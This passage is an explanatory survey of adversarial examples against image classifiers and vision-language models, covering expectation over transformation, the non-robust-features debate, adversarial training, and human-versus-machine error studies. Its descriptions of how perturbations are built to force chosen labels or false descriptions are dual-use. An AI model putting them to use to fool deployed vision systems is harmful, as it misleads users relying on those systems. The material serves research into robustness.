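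*Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested the linear explanation. Many networks divide their possible inputs into regions, and within each region they behave exactly like a weighted sum. If the linear explanation were strictly true, a photograph and its altered version should lie in the same region. They lay in different regions, and the network was less linear in the direction of the attack than in a random direction. The explanation is therefore not literally true of deep networks, but it still shows why the number of pixels matters, because many small effects can add up even when the network isn't exactly linear.

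### Why turning the picture brings back the cat

Surprisingly small changes to the altered pictures undid the error. When labsix rotated its cat picture slightly, Inception v3 labelled it "tabby cat" again. In OpenAI's example, enlarging the picture by 0.2 percent put "tabby cat" back ahead of "desktop computer".

On a picture 299 pixels wide, that enlargement moves the outermost pixels by less than a third of a pixel. But it also blends each pixel's value with those of its neighbours, and the alteration depends on particular changes at particular positions. The cat is still visible after the blending, because its outline and fur extend over many pixels, but much of the alteration may be lost.

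Some adversarial examples still work after being printed and photographed. Kurakin and colleagues printed altered pictures on an office printer, photographed the pages with a phone and gave the photographs to Inception v3, which mislabeled many of them. However, they allowed each pixel value to change by up to 16 steps out of 255, and they counted any wrong label as a success, which is much easier than getting the model to keep giving one particular wrong label.

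To make a chosen label last, the researchers behind labsix averaged over many views of the picture. Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, called this expectation over transformation. Instead of raising the confidence for one fixed view, the program looks for an altered picture x′ that maximises

E[log P(y | t(x′))] − λ × E[d(t(x′), t(x))]

Here x is the original picture, y is the chosen label, and t is a random transformation, such as a rotation or a change in brightness or distance. P is the classifier's confidence, and E is the average over all the transformations. In the second part, which keeps the change small, d measures the difference in colour between the altered and original pictures, and λ sets how much that difference counts.

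The logarithm gives a low average to an alteration that works from only one angle. Suppose there are just two views. An alteration that gets 99% confidence in "guacamole" from one view and 1% from the other has an average logarithm of −2.31. One that gets 60% from both has an average of −0.51, so the program selects it.

For Athalye's cat, the program averaged its results at each step over ten random rotations of the picture, up to 45 degrees either way. It could also change each color value in a pixel by up to 8 levels out of 255, four times the earlier limit. The resulting picture kept the label "guacamole" when rotated.

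Athalye and colleagues then tested the method on a larger scale, always with randomly chosen target labels:

| Test | Views given the chosen label | Views labelled correctly |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 flat pictures, simulated views | 96.4% | 0.9% |
| 200 textured 3D objects, simulated views | 83.4% | 1.1% |
| Printed turtle, 100 photographs | 82% | 2% |
| Printed baseball, 100 photographs | 59% | 10% |

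The classifier also misidentified some of the originals. It correctly identified about 70% of views of the unaltered flat pictures and 69% of views of the unaltered simulated objects, but it recognised the unaltered printed turtle and baseball every time.

By labsix's own figures, the network labelled 18 of the turtle photographs something other than "rifle" and 41 of the baseball photographs something other than "espresso". The group's post nevertheless said that the network gave the objects those labels from every angle.

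A change that has to work from many angles generally has to be larger, and Athalye and colleagues say that some of theirs are noticeable. By their measure of colour difference, the changes to the 3D objects were about a hundred times as large as those to the flat pictures. People could still tell what the objects were, but the change to the turtle was easier to notice than the change to the cat.

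When the network didn't label the turtle "rifle", its most common answers were "revolver", "holster" and "assault rifle". For the baseball, it often chose "coffee" or "bakery". If the alterations had only exploited a quirk tied to a single label, there would be no obvious reason for the other mistakes to be so closely related to it. The patterns seem to have contained something that the network associates more generally with guns or coffee.

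### Real clues that people miss

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), including two members of labsix, later proposed a different explanation in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*. They argued that photographs contain patterns that people don't notice but that help predict the label, so networks learn these patterns along with ears and tails. An adversarial example changes the faint patterns and leaves the ears and tails as they were.

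They define such features for a task with two labels, y = +1 and y = −1. A feature f gives each picture x a number, scaled so that the average over all pictures is zero. The feature is useful if the average of y × f(x) is above zero, so it tends to point to the correct label. It is robust if the average stays above zero even when an opponent makes the worst permitted change to every picture. They call a feature non-robust if it is useful but fails this second test.

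For example, suppose that cats have the label +1 and dogs −1, and that some faint pattern averages +0.3 in photographs of cats and −0.3 in photographs of dogs. The label times the pattern's value, y × f(x), averages 0.3, so the pattern helps distinguish cats from dogs. If an invisible change can shift the pattern's value by 0.5 in either direction, an attacker can lower this average to −0.2, and the pattern then indicates the wrong animal.

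To test whether such clues exist, Ilyas and colleagues trained networks on pictures that all appeared to have the wrong label:

1. They trained an ordinary classifier on correctly labelled photographs.
2. They altered each photograph slightly so that this classifier gave it a different label. A dog, for instance, might now get the label "cat".
3. They saved the altered picture with the new label. To a person, it was a photograph of a dog labelled "cat".
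4. They trained a new network on these pictures alone, then tested it on ordinary photographs with correct labels.

If the alterations had been meaningless, the new network should have learned nothing useful about real cats. In fact, it did far better than guessing. The researchers ran the experiment on CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny photographs in ten classes, and on a reduced version of ImageNet:

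| Training pictures | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 | Accuracy on reduced ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary photographs, correct labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered photographs, new labels chosen at random | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered photographs, each class given another fixed label | 43.7% | 64.4% |

The last row has the lowest scores but is the best evidence. In that version, every dog might be labelled "cat", so a network could do well in training by learning to call anything shaped like a dog a "cat", but it would then get ordinary dogs wrong. The network still scored 43.7%, compared with 10% for guessing among ten classes, so it must have learned a good deal from the faint patterns, even though the visible features pointed to the wrong answer.

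This would also explain why an adversarial example made for one network often fools another. Two networks trained on similar photographs will probably pick up similar faint patterns. Ilyas and colleagues found that the network designs that learned most from the altered pictures were also most easily fooled by adversarial examples made for the original classifier.

### Some adversarial examples are just faults

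The paper caused so much discussion that the online journal Distill invited other researchers to test it. *A Discussion of Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Engstrom, Gilmer and colleagues, 2019) reports that Gabriel Goh and Preetum Nakkiran each successfully repeated the relabelling experiment, although both had been sceptical.

Researchers disagreed about how far the conclusion goes. Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, suspected that the alterations might also contain faint traces of ordinary visible features. In the version with random labels, a simple classifier restricted to robust features reached 23.5% on CIFAR-10, compared with a total of 63.3%, so visible features explain part of that result. (Goh gives the total as 88%, which is the figure for ImageNet.) In the version with fixed labels, the same classifier reached only 6.8%, which is worse than guessing,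 so leaked visible features can't explain that version's total of 43.7%.

*Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too* (Nakkiran, 2019) describes adversarial examples that don't contain useful clues. Nakkiran designed each alteration to fool one network while ten similar networks still gave the right answer. The alterations fooled the first network 98.6% of the time. On a newly trained network, they produced the label Nakkiran had chosen only 0.8% of the time, compared with 52.1% for standard alterations.

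The relabelling experiment failed with these pictures too. A network trained on them classified 2.5% of ordinary photographs correctly, compared with 23.7% for one trained on the standard kind in Nakkiran's version of the test. It had learned the visible features with their wrong labels. So a network can also have weaknesses unrelated to real patterns in photographs.

Eric Wallace pointed out in *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data* that networks can also learn from other kinds of wrong labels, including another network's ordinary mistakes, so perhaps the new network was just copying the old one. In *Discussion and Author Responses*, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019) agreed that something is copied but argued that this supports their view. If a classifier associates green backgrounds with frogs and labels a horse in a field "frog", a second network can learn from this mistake that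 green suggests frogs. This helps it recognize real frogs only because frogs really do tend to appear against green backgrounds.

They also said they never meant to claim that all adversarial examples come from useful features, or that the photographs alone cause them. Their actual claim is weaker than the title of their paper suggests, but the experiment with fixed labels supports it well. It is much less clear what the faint patterns look like. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) questions whether the patterns are useful at all outside the kind of training that Ilyas and colleagues used.

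A newer explanation, from *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (Gorton and Lewis, 2025), is based on how networks store features. A network can represent more features than it has numbers to represent them with by letting the features overlap, which researchers call superposition. For example, a network could store three features in two numbers by giving them directions 120 degrees apart. Raising one feature by 1 would then lower the reading for each of the others by 0.5. With thousands of overlapping features, small changes to many unrelated ones could add up to a large change in the one that matters.

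This overlap between features could explain why the alterations look like meaningless noise. But *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) concludes that overlap is enough to make a network vulnerable but is not required, so other causes remain possible.

The explanations may also be compatible. *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (2026) argues that networks trained to resist adversarial examples drop non-robust features and, with fewer features left to store, overlap them less. In a test on artificial data, where the researchers knew in advance which features were robust, the network dropped exactly the non-robust ones. Gorton and Lewis think superposition might be the main cause but acknowledge that no explanation is widely accepted.

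### What it costs to resist

The main defence is adversarial training. At each training step, the program looks for a small change to the picture that makes the network do as badly as possible, then adjusts the weights so that the network gets the altered picture right. In the terms of Ilyas and colleagues, this makes non-robust features useless in training, because the program keeps changing them to indicate a wrong label.

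Goodfellow and colleagues used an early version on handwritten digits and reduced a network's error rate on adversarial examples from 89.4% to 17.9%. When the network did make a mistake, though, its average confidence was still 81.4%.

Photographs are harder. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 30 adversarially trained ImageNet classifiers with ordinary networks of the same designs. The adversarially trained networks got 73.1% of unaltered pictures right on average, 8.5 percentage points lower than the ordinary networks. When a standard set of attacks could change each colour value by up to 4 steps out of 255, their accuracy fell to 46.7%. The most robust one got 78.8% right without an attack and 62.1% with one.

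Even the best of these classifiers, which date from 2019 to 2024, failed on more than a third of the pictures under attack. It got about one in six of all the pictures wrong only after they were altered. The average accuracy gap may be larger than 8.5 points, because Bunzel took many of the comparison figures from networks trained with older methods, and newer methods give better results.

The loss of accuracy makes sense if the faint patterns are real clues, because a network that has to ignore them has less information to work with.

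### Newer models

Vision-language models have the same weakness. *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025) found that two open models, LLaVA-1.5 and Llama 3.2 Vision, answered questions about pictures less accurately when the pictures were slightly altered. Llama was less accurate on the unaltered pictures, but its accuracy fell less.

Zhang, Narayan and Sarkar (2026), in *It Takes Little to Rewrite Perception*, set a stricter test for Qwen3-VL, a recent open model. They altered each picture to make the model describe a different picture. Complete success required the model to name the false object as the main one, answer "yes" when asked whether it was there, and answer "no" when asked about the real object. With changes of up to 4 steps out of 255, they succeeded completely for 38% of 469 pairs of pictures. For 81%, the model at least said that the false object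 was present.

Sometimes the model combined the two pictures. After the researchers altered a photograph of a dog on sunlit stone steps, the model described a tabby cat lying on the steps. A system that chooses from a fixed list of labels can't produce such a mixture, and a reader can't tell from the fluent description that anything is wrong.

The researchers had full access to the model, and their alterations didn't have to survive compression or resizing. The 38% therefore shows how sensitive the model is under ideal conditions for an attacker. It is weak evidence of the risk to a public service that keeps its model private and processes pictures before using them.

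In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) tested whether networks trained to ignore invisible patterns classify pictures more like people do. They took four of these "adversarially trained" classifiers and used a picture-generating program to make 1,008 pictures on which two of the classifiers confidently disagreed, for example about whether a picture showed a golden retriever or a lion. Sixty people then chose between the two labels.

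Each of the four classifiers matched people's choices between 48.6% and 51.3% of the time, about as often as guessing would. The average had to be 50% because the two classifiers in each pair always gave opposite answers, so exactly one of them matched each person's choice. Scores near 50% therefore don't show that the classifiers were poor at matching people, but they do show that none of the four was clearly closer to people than the others.

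A fairer comparison used 17 other adversarially trained classifiers, which were not used to make the pictures. They matched people's choices 67.3% of the time on average, while people matched each other 81.3% of the time. The pictures were unusually contentious, so the gap on everyday photographs may well be smaller. Still, classifiers trained to resist invisible changes often gave a different answer from the one most people chose for these pictures.

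## Do people make the same mistakes under the same conditions?

People and classifiers rarely identify images under the same conditions. A person can study a photograph of a dragonfly for as long as they like, answer in their own words, and reject "banana" because it makes no sense. A classifier normally processes the picture once and must return a label from its list. An absurd answer may therefore result from how the classifier processes pictures, or just from these constraints.

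### What a system knows and what it does

Psychologists face the same problem when they test infants and animals. *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* (Firestone, 2020) applies their solution to machines by separating what a system knows (its competence) from what it does when tested (its performance). For example, babies seem to know about gravity, because they stare longer at an object floating without support than at one resting on a surface. They still drop their toys, probably because they can't yet control their hands well.

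Some differences remain even when the test is fairer. Chimpanzees don't learn to speak English, but that might only be because their vocal tracts aren't suited to speech. Researchers therefore tried to teach American Sign Language to a chimpanzee named Nim Chimpsky. Nim learned some words and short phrases but never the grammar, which makes it more likely that chimpanzees lack the competence for language.

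Firestone suggests making comparisons between people and machines fairer by giving the machine human limits, giving people the machine's limits, or adapting the task to each.

A study of cropped photographs shows why adapting the task can matter. In 2016, Ullman and colleagues cropped or blurred photographs step by step until most people could no longer name the object. People's accuracy fell suddenly, and the size of this drop is called the "recognition gap". If 90% of people recognise one crop and 20% recognise the next, slightly smaller one, the gap is 0.7. *Five Points to Check when Comparing Visual Perception in Humans and Machines* (Funke, Borowski and colleagues, 2020) gives the average gap as 0.71 for people and 0.14 for machines. Ullman's team concluded that human vision uses features that the machines of the time did not.

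However, the crops came from a search for the point at which people fail. Firestone reports that when Funke and colleagues ran the same search on a network, its accuracy also dropped sharply at some point, although the network needed different parts of the picture than people did.

Firestone also describes a machine failure that unequal test conditions don't explain. Nine convolutional networks trained to judge whether two shapes were the same or different did no better than guessing, or only slightly better. People given the same two answers to choose from find this task trivial.

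### A cat for 63 milliseconds

Adversarial examples may seem to fool only machines because people don't receive the information that misleads the machine. Some alterations to an image are too small to change any pixel value on an ordinary screen, and the eye blurs everything away from the centre of gaze.

In *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Human and Computer Vision*, Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018) tried to remove this difference. They added an imitation of the eye's blurring to some of ten convolutional networks, then altered photographs until all ten gave the wrong answer. Each colour value could change by up to 32 steps out of 255, enough for people to notice.

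They then showed the pictures to 38 people for 63 milliseconds each (71 in some sessions), followed by ten patterns of visual noise. People had about two seconds to press one of two buttons. The choice in each session was between cat and dog, spider and snake, or broccoli and cabbage. With so little time, people make mistakes even on unaltered photographs, so a small effect of the alteration can show up. The brain also has little time to send signals back from later stages of vision to earlier ones, which most classifiers can't do.

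For comparison, the researchers also showed people photographs in which the alteration, but not the photograph itself, was upside down. This kept the amount of distortion the same but no longer matched it to the picture. A ResNet that the researchers hadn't used to make the alterations mistook 87% of the altered cats and dogs for the other animal, but only 1.3% of those with the upside-down alteration.

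The effect on people was much weaker. Of the 35 people who judged cats and dogs, 22 were less accurate when the alteration was the right way up than when it was upside down. The same was true of 16 of the 24 people who judged spiders and snakes, and 23 of the 32 who judged broccoli and cabbage. A later paper by several of the same researchers, which appears to report the same experiment, estimates that the alteration raised people's error rate by 4 to 9 percentage points.

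People might have made more errors just because the alteration hid important details. To check, Elsayed and colleagues also altered photographs of unrelated things, such as an aeroplane, towards "cat" or "dog", and made people choose between those two answers. In all three groups, people chose the intended answer more than half the time. Hidden details can't explain that, because neither answer was right.

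The main problem is that the alterations in this last test were large, up to 40 steps, so the program may have partly drawn a dog instead of exploiting a hidden weakness. One altered cat looks like a dog even when viewed for a long time, and the researchers ask whether it is a cat that fools people or has become a picture of a dog. Most of the other pictures clearly showed the original animal when people had longer to look.

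### Which omelette looks more like a cat?

In *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (2023), Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues used much smaller alterations, of 2 to 16 steps, and removed the time limit. They showed participants two altered versions of the same picture side by side and asked which looked more like, for example, a cat. The picture might show an omelette, so its obvious content didn't help them choose. Each of the three main experiments had about 390 participants.

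The experiments differed in what people compared:

- In one, both versions showed the thing in question, such as a cat. The researchers had altered one to look more like a cat to the networks and the other to look less like one.
- In another, the picture showed something else. One version had an alteration towards "cat", and the other had the same alteration flipped from left to right.
- In the last, the researchers had altered the two versions towards different answers, such as "cat" and "truck". Some blocks of questions asked which looked more like a cat, and others which looked more like a truck.

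In all three, people chose the version that the networks favoured, on average 3 to 7 percentage points more often than they would have by guessing. Even a change of 2 steps, the limit used for Athalye's first guacamole cat, had a measurable effect.

The researchers acknowledge a flaw in each design. The alteration might make a cat look more catlike just by sharpening the photograph. With the flipped alterations, people might pick whichever version looks more distorted. People did find the targeted versions more distorted, but a further check indicated that this didn't determine their choices. The cat-or-truck design avoids both problems, because people's answers about the same two pictures changed with the question. But the question is strange, and people may have understood it in different ways.

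The bigger limitation is that the effect on people was small. In the cat-or-truck experiment, people made the intended choice 52% of the time when the change was 2 steps, while a network not used to make the alterations did so 85.3% of the time. On a scale where 0 is guessing and 1 is always making the intended choice, people scored 0.04 and the network 0.71.

People also made few errors when they had to say what a single altered picture showed, even with changes of 16 steps. Still, the experiments suggest that the faint patterns Ilyas and colleagues found in photographs can influence people a little when nothing else helps them choose.

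Alterations made with vision transformers also swayed people more easily than those made with convolutional networks did, perhaps because the transformers' alterations followed the edges in the picture more closely.

### Guessing what the machine answered

In *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, Zhou and Firestone (2018) tested people under the machine's limits. In most of their eight experiments, people had to guess how a network had labelled a picture. The pictures came from five collections that other researchers had made to fool networks. One included labsix's turtle and similar objects, and others had abstract patterns that networks labelled with high confidence as familiar things.

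In the first experiment, 200 people saw 48 abstract patterns, each with AlexNet's label and a random label from another pattern. They picked AlexNet's label 74% of the time. The patterns included a round golden blob that AlexNet labelled "bagel". To see whether people relied on more than colour, the researchers then asked them to choose between AlexNet's first and second choices, which for the blob were "bagel" and "pretzel". People still tended to pick the first.

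Many of the patterns look a bit like their labels. Nobody would spontaneously call a set of black, white and grey bars a crossword puzzle, but that label may be the best choice if the alternatives are a school bus, a bagel and a starfish. Firestone points out that AlexNet also has to pick the best label from its list. In the published version of *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, Zhou and Firestone conclude that people and machines share at least some of the features they use, or could use, to match pictures with labels.

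Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020), in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, argued that the agreement between people and AlexNet was much weaker than it appeared. Zhou and Firestone reported that 88% of participants agreed with AlexNet more often than chance when choosing among all 48 labels. But this figure included everyone who matched AlexNet on just two of the 48 patterns, and half of those who matched it on one.

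This measure is lenient, because about 45% of people guessing blindly would count as agreeing with AlexNet. A blind guesser has a 1 in 48 chance of matching AlexNet on each pattern, which gives a 26% chance of matching on two or more patterns and a 37% chance of matching on exactly one. Counting everyone in the first group and half of the second (about 19%) gives the 45%.

Dujmović and colleagues calculated how often people picked the network's answer on average:

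| Task | Agreement with the network | Guessing |
|---|---|---|
| Abstract patterns, network's label or a random one | 74% | 50% |
| Abstract patterns, network's first or second choice | 62% | 50% |
| Abstract patterns, all 48 labels | 10% | 2% |
| Patterns like television static, eight choices | 29% | 12.5% |
| Altered handwritten digits, nine choices | 16% | 11% |
| Photographs with a small altered patch, two choices | 73% | 50% |
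| 3D objects, two choices | 60% | 50% |

When people could choose from all 48 labels, they matched AlexNet on about five patterns each. None of the 335 people in the two versions of this task matched it on half of the patterns. Much of the agreement came from a few patterns that plainly looked like their labels, such as one of a chain-link fence.

How often people agreed with the network also depended heavily on the other labels offered. AlexNet labelled a bright orange curve "volcano". Dujmović and colleagues gave people "lighter", "missile" and "table lamp" as alternatives, which can all have a similar orange curve. Across ten patterns with competing labels like these, people agreed with the network 28.5% of the time, barely above the 25% expected from guessing. With random alternatives, they agreed 49.8% of the time. The network's confidence in its answers was above 99%, even though it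 was choosing from all 1,000 labels.

The researchers made that test hard by choosing alternatives that seemed to them to fit the patterns. People appear more similar to the network when the alternatives are random than when they are carefully chosen. Together, the results suggest that people can often see why a network gave an answer but would seldom have chosen it themselves.

### Measuring whether two observers fail on the same pictures

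Comparing accuracies can't show whether people and machines make the same mistakes, because two observers can both get 80% right and fail on completely different pictures. In *Beyond accuracy*, Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020) therefore measured error consistency, which is how much more often two observers get the same pictures wrong than you would expect from their accuracies alone.

If the observers have accuracies p₁ and p₂ and their errors are unrelated, they will both be right or both be wrong on this share of the pictures:

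c_exp = p₁ × p₂ + (1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂)

If c_obs is the share on which they actually are both right or both wrong, the error consistency, written κ (kappa), is

κ = (c_obs − c_exp) / (1 − c_exp)

A value of 1 means they fail on exactly the same pictures, 0 means no more overlap than chance would produce, and a negative value means less.

Suppose that a person and a classifier each get 80 of 100 pictures right. If their mistakes were independent, they would be expected to agree, meaning both be right or both be wrong, on 68 pictures (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68). If they agree on 84, the error consistency is (0.84 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.5. They both get 12 pictures wrong, compared with the 4 expected by chance.

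The measure does not depend on which wrong answer each observer gives. If a person labels a chihuahua "cat" and a classifier labels it "bagel", both are wrong and the picture counts as agreement. A high score shows that the same pictures are hard for both observers, but the observers may make very different mistakes on them.

### Networks agree with networks

Geirhos and colleagues first applied the measure to data from the earlier experiments on shape and texture. On the cue-conflict images, such as the cat with elephant skin, the results were:

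| Pair of observers | Error consistency |
|---|---|
| ResNet-50 and CORnet-S | 0.711 |
| Two people | 0.331 |
| AlexNet and a person | 0.080 |
| ResNet-50 and a person | 0.068 |
| CORnet-S and a person | 0.066 |

CORnet-S is a network with feedback connections, modelled on the primate visual system. It still made almost the same errors as ResNet-50, an ordinary network, and its errors were no closer to people's. Across 16 convolutional networks, those with better accuracy on ImageNet made more human-like errors on black silhouettes, but not on cue-conflict images or line drawings.

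The low scores between networks and people look worse than they are, because two observers with very different accuracies can't get a high score. For cue-conflict images, the outline counts as the correct answer. Suppose that a person gets 80% of them right and a network that mostly follows texture gets 20%. Even if the person is right on every image that the network gets right, they are both right or both wrong on only 40%. Chance alone would produce 32% agreement, so the highest possible score is (0.40 − 0.32) / (1 − 0.32), or about 0.12.

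Silhouettes allow a fairer comparison. People got 75% right on average and the networks 54%, so the score for agreement between their errors could reach about 0.56. The networks' errors still matched one another more closely than people's did. This was also true of line drawings, where the networks' agreement with people was close to zero.

A year later, *Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision* (Geirhos, Narayanappa and colleagues, 2021) reported a larger comparison, of 52 models and 90 people on 17 sets of pictures, including sketches, silhouettes and photographs with blur or noise. The test for people was much like the one with the cue-conflict images, and showed each picture for 0.2 seconds.

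By then, the best models were more accurate than people on most of the sets. A vision transformer trained on 14 million pictures had a higher average accuracy than people across all 17 sets. But the people saw each picture only briefly, and they might have done better with more time.

The models still failed on different pictures than people did, and most models failed on the same pictures as each other. Training on ten to a thousand times as many pictures brought the models' errors closer to people's in many of the tests, but not all.

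On the newer *LAION-C* (2025), a set of distorted pictures designed to challenge models trained on huge web collections, error consistency between people and models ranged from 0.15 to 0.45. Only one person answered for each picture, so the data can't show how closely two people would agree, or how close 0.45 comes to that level.

The newest measurement, *HumanVQA* (2026), does include a comparison between people. It put 960 questions about pictures to vision-language models and to people online. Some people only glimpsed the picture, while others knew beforehand what to look for. The study compared the models' errors with the majority answer in each group, and the highest agreement score was about 0.4. Among people who knew what to look for, one person's errors matched those of the rest with a score of 0.63.

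These scores aren't directly comparable with the 0.068 for ResNet-50, because the pictures and tasks were different and a majority answer contains fewer careless slips than one person's answers. Within HumanVQA, though, the best models' scores were about two thirds of the way from chance to the level of agreement among people. ResNet-50's score on the 2020 cue-conflict images was only about a fifth of the way, partly because its low accuracy limited the score.

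### Halfway between a duck and a rabbit

Measuring error consistency requires pictures with a correct answer. In *Probing Human–Machine Perceptual Alignment with Semantically Ambiguous Images*, Hu, DuTell and colleagues (2026) instead used pictures that were partly one animal and partly another, and looked for the point at which each observer's answer changed.

They made the pictures with Stable Diffusion, a program that generates pictures from text. The program first turns a prompt into lists of numbers, so the researchers could mix two prompts by calculation:

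mixed prompt = (1 − α) × "a duck" + α × "a rabbit"

The prompt is pure duck when α is 0 and pure rabbit when α is 1. The researchers made 300 pictures by combining five values of α from 0.3 to 0.7, six settings for how strictly the program followed the prompt, and ten random starting points. They made another 300 by mixing "an elephant" with "a rabbit".

People saw each picture for half a second and chose between the two animals. The analysis included answers from 19 people for the ducks and 20 for the elephants. Eight ImageNet classifiers processed the same pictures. The classifiers had 1,000 labels, so the researchers averaged each classifier's confidence over the labels for each animal and compared only those two averages. If "rabbit" had 70% of the sum of the two averages, a simulated observer answered "rabbit" with a probability of 70%.

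The boundary is the value of α at which an observer answers "rabbit" half the time. These are the boundaries for people and four of the classifiers at one of the middle settings:

| Observer | Duck–rabbit boundary | Elephant–rabbit boundary |
|---|---|---|
| People | 0.480 | 0.501 |
| Vision transformer | 0.455 | 0.464 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.419 | 0.490 |
| AlexNet | 0.418 | 0.523 |
| CORnet-S | 0.399 | 0.487 |

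The classifiers switched to "rabbit" while the prompt was still more duck than rabbit. Across all six settings, people's boundary was between 0.47 and 0.49, while the classifiers' were between 0.36 and 0.46. At the mixture where ResNet-50 was evenly split, people would have answered "rabbit" a little under a fifth of the time, judging by the curve fitted to their answers.

The differences were smaller for elephants and rabbits, and AlexNet leaned towards "elephant" instead. Most classifiers also changed their answers more abruptly than people did. Near the duck–rabbit boundary at this setting, raising α by 0.01 increased the share of "rabbit" answers by about 6 percentage points for people and 8 for ResNet-50. People's inattention or tiredness could explain some of that difference.

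Seven of the eight classifiers got all 120 pictures of pure ducks and rabbits right, and the eighth, AlexNet, got one wrong. For mixed pictures, a boundary close to 0.5 isn't necessarily more correct, because the halfway point between two prompts may not be a picture that is half duck and half rabbit.

The list of labels may also have shifted the boundary. The researchers' only duck labels were "drake", a male duck, and "red-breasted merganser", while the rabbit labels were "wood rabbit", "hare" and "Angora". A half-formed duck may fit neither duck label well, which would push the classifiers towards "rabbit". ImageNet's two elephant labels cover elephants much better, and the bias was smaller with elephants. Hu and colleagues leave open whether the bias comes from the classifiers' training or from the generated pictures.

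Researchers could use the same method on one of Zack's pairs, mixing "a chihuahua" with "a bagel" to test whether classifiers switch from dog to food at the same point as people. Yao gave the original chihuahua-and-muffin tiles only to machines. A simpler test would be to show those tiles to people for 63 milliseconds, as Elsayed and colleagues did with their cats and dogs, and count how many muffins people take for dogs.

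## Do neural networks group animals and food as people do?

Most people would forgive a classifier for labeling a chihuahua "papillon", but "bagel" seems ridiculous because people sort the world into a few broad kinds, including animals and food, and a bagel is the wrong kind. A neural network may not sort things this way, and its usual training doesn't require it to.

### The training penalty ignores meaning

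The usual training penalty, the negative logarithm of the confidence in the correct label, is called the cross-entropy loss. The other labels affect it only through their combined share, which is whatever the correct label leaves over. Suppose that two classifiers process the same photograph of a chihuahua:

| | Chihuahua | Papillon | Bagel | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier A | 60% | 39% | 1% | 0.51 |
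| Classifier B | 60% | 1% | 39% | 0.51 |

Classifier B comes much closer to an absurd answer than A but gets the same penalty. A penalty that accounted for severity would be higher for B. In the simplified tree used earlier, "papillon" is 1 step from "chihuahua" and "bagel" is 4. Weighting each wrong label's probability by its distance gives 0.39 × 1 + 0.01 × 4 = 0.43 for A, and 0.01 × 1 + 0.39 × 4 = 1.57 for B.

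The corrections based on the penalty also don't depend on what the labels mean. For each wrong label, the gradient with respect to its score equals the classifier's confidence in that label. Training therefore pushes down the score for "papillon" 39 times as hard as the score for "bagel" in classifier A, and does the reverse in classifier B.

Networks still learn some of the hierarchy, because things of the same kind often look alike. Chihuahuas and papillons share fur, ears and dark eyes, so the features that raise the score for one often raise it for the other. But a dog can look more like a muffin than like a fish, even though dogs and fish are both animals. To find out whether a network's representations group images by appearance or by meaning, researchers need pictures in which the two conflict.

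### A mug shaped like a cow

In *The Ventral Visual Pathway Represents Animal Appearance over Animacy*, Bracci, Ritchie and colleagues (2019) used nine sets of three pictures. Each set showed an animal, an ordinary object, and a version of the object that looked like the animal, such as a cow, a mug and a cow-shaped mug.

The researchers asked people to arrange all 27 pictures on a screen so that similar ones were close together, and let them decide what "similar" meant. For two convolutional networks, VGG-19 and GoogLeNet, they compared the lists of scores that each network produced for the pictures just before the softmax. They then checked how well each set of similarities matched two ideal patterns. In one, the lookalikes belonged with the ordinary objects, because neither is alive. In the other, they belonged with the animals, because they look like animals. A correlation of 1 would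 be a perfect match, and 0 would be no match:

| Source of the similarities | Grouping by whether it is alive | Grouping by whether it looks like an animal |
|---|---|---|
| People's arrangements | 0.66 | 0.41 |
| VGG-19 | 0.73 | −0.04 |
| GoogLeNet | 0.55 | −0.01 |

People considered both what a thing looked like and what it was, but gave more weight to what it was. The networks' scores showed no sign that the networks grouped the lookalikes with the animals.

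The researchers also scanned people's brains while showing them the pictures, and analysed the results for 16 people. They focused on the ventral occipitotemporal cortex, a region on the underside of the brain that is important for recognising objects. There, the activity for a cow mug was more like the activity for a cow than for a mug. This was true even when people had to say whether each picture showed a living animal, which a cow mug is not.

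The front part of the region did distinguish lookalikes from real animals to some extent. But its activity carried more information about which animal a lookalike resembled than about which object it was. For instance, the researchers could match the activity for a duck-shaped kettle to the activity for a duck, but not reliably to the activity for an ordinary kettle.

Here the networks agreed with people's considered judgement, while part of the human visual system went by surface resemblance. This finding runs against the popular view that machines rely on how a thing looks, whereas people recognise what it is.

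This doesn't prove that the networks had anything like the idea of a living thing. A cow mug and a plain mug may share a handle, a size and a glazed surface, and the researchers had matched each lookalike closely to its object. Even in raw pixels, a lookalike was more similar to its own object than to the other objects. A network could therefore group the two mugs by appearance alone. Also, not all systems favor the object over the animal. In Yao's trial, Google's service scored the dog-shaped cupcakes higher as a "dog like mammal" than as a cake.

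Timing may explain part of the difference between people's judgements and their brain activity. Chen, Leys and colleagues (2023), in *The representational dynamics of the animal appearance bias in human visual cortex*, measured brain responses over time with electrodes on the scalp. The first responses to lookalikes were very similar to the responses to animals. Signals that reflected what the objects really were came later and were weaker. People arranging pictures on a screen have plenty of time for these later signals to affect their judgements, and Bracci and colleagues suggest that a test based on quick reactions might have matched the visual cortex better.

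### Where the bias towards animals may come from

Bracci and colleagues speculated that evolution had favoured this bias, since mistaking a bush for a lion is safer than the reverse. People may instead learn it as children, from cuddly toys and picture books and from hearing adults call a toy bear a bear.

Duyck, Costantino and colleagues (2024), in *A computational deep learning investigation of animacy perception in the human brain*, tested what it would take to produce the same bias in a network. They started with AlexNet, already trained on ImageNet, and retrained its last two layers in different ways. One version learned to put animals and lookalikes in one class and ordinary objects in the other. A second version learned to put the lookalikes with the objects. They then tested the networks on 99 pictures and compared the similarities with the same two ideal patterns:

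| Training | Lookalikes grouped with objects | Lookalikes grouped with animals |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet only | 0.60 | 0.07 |
| Lookalikes labelled as objects | 0.70 | 0.13 |
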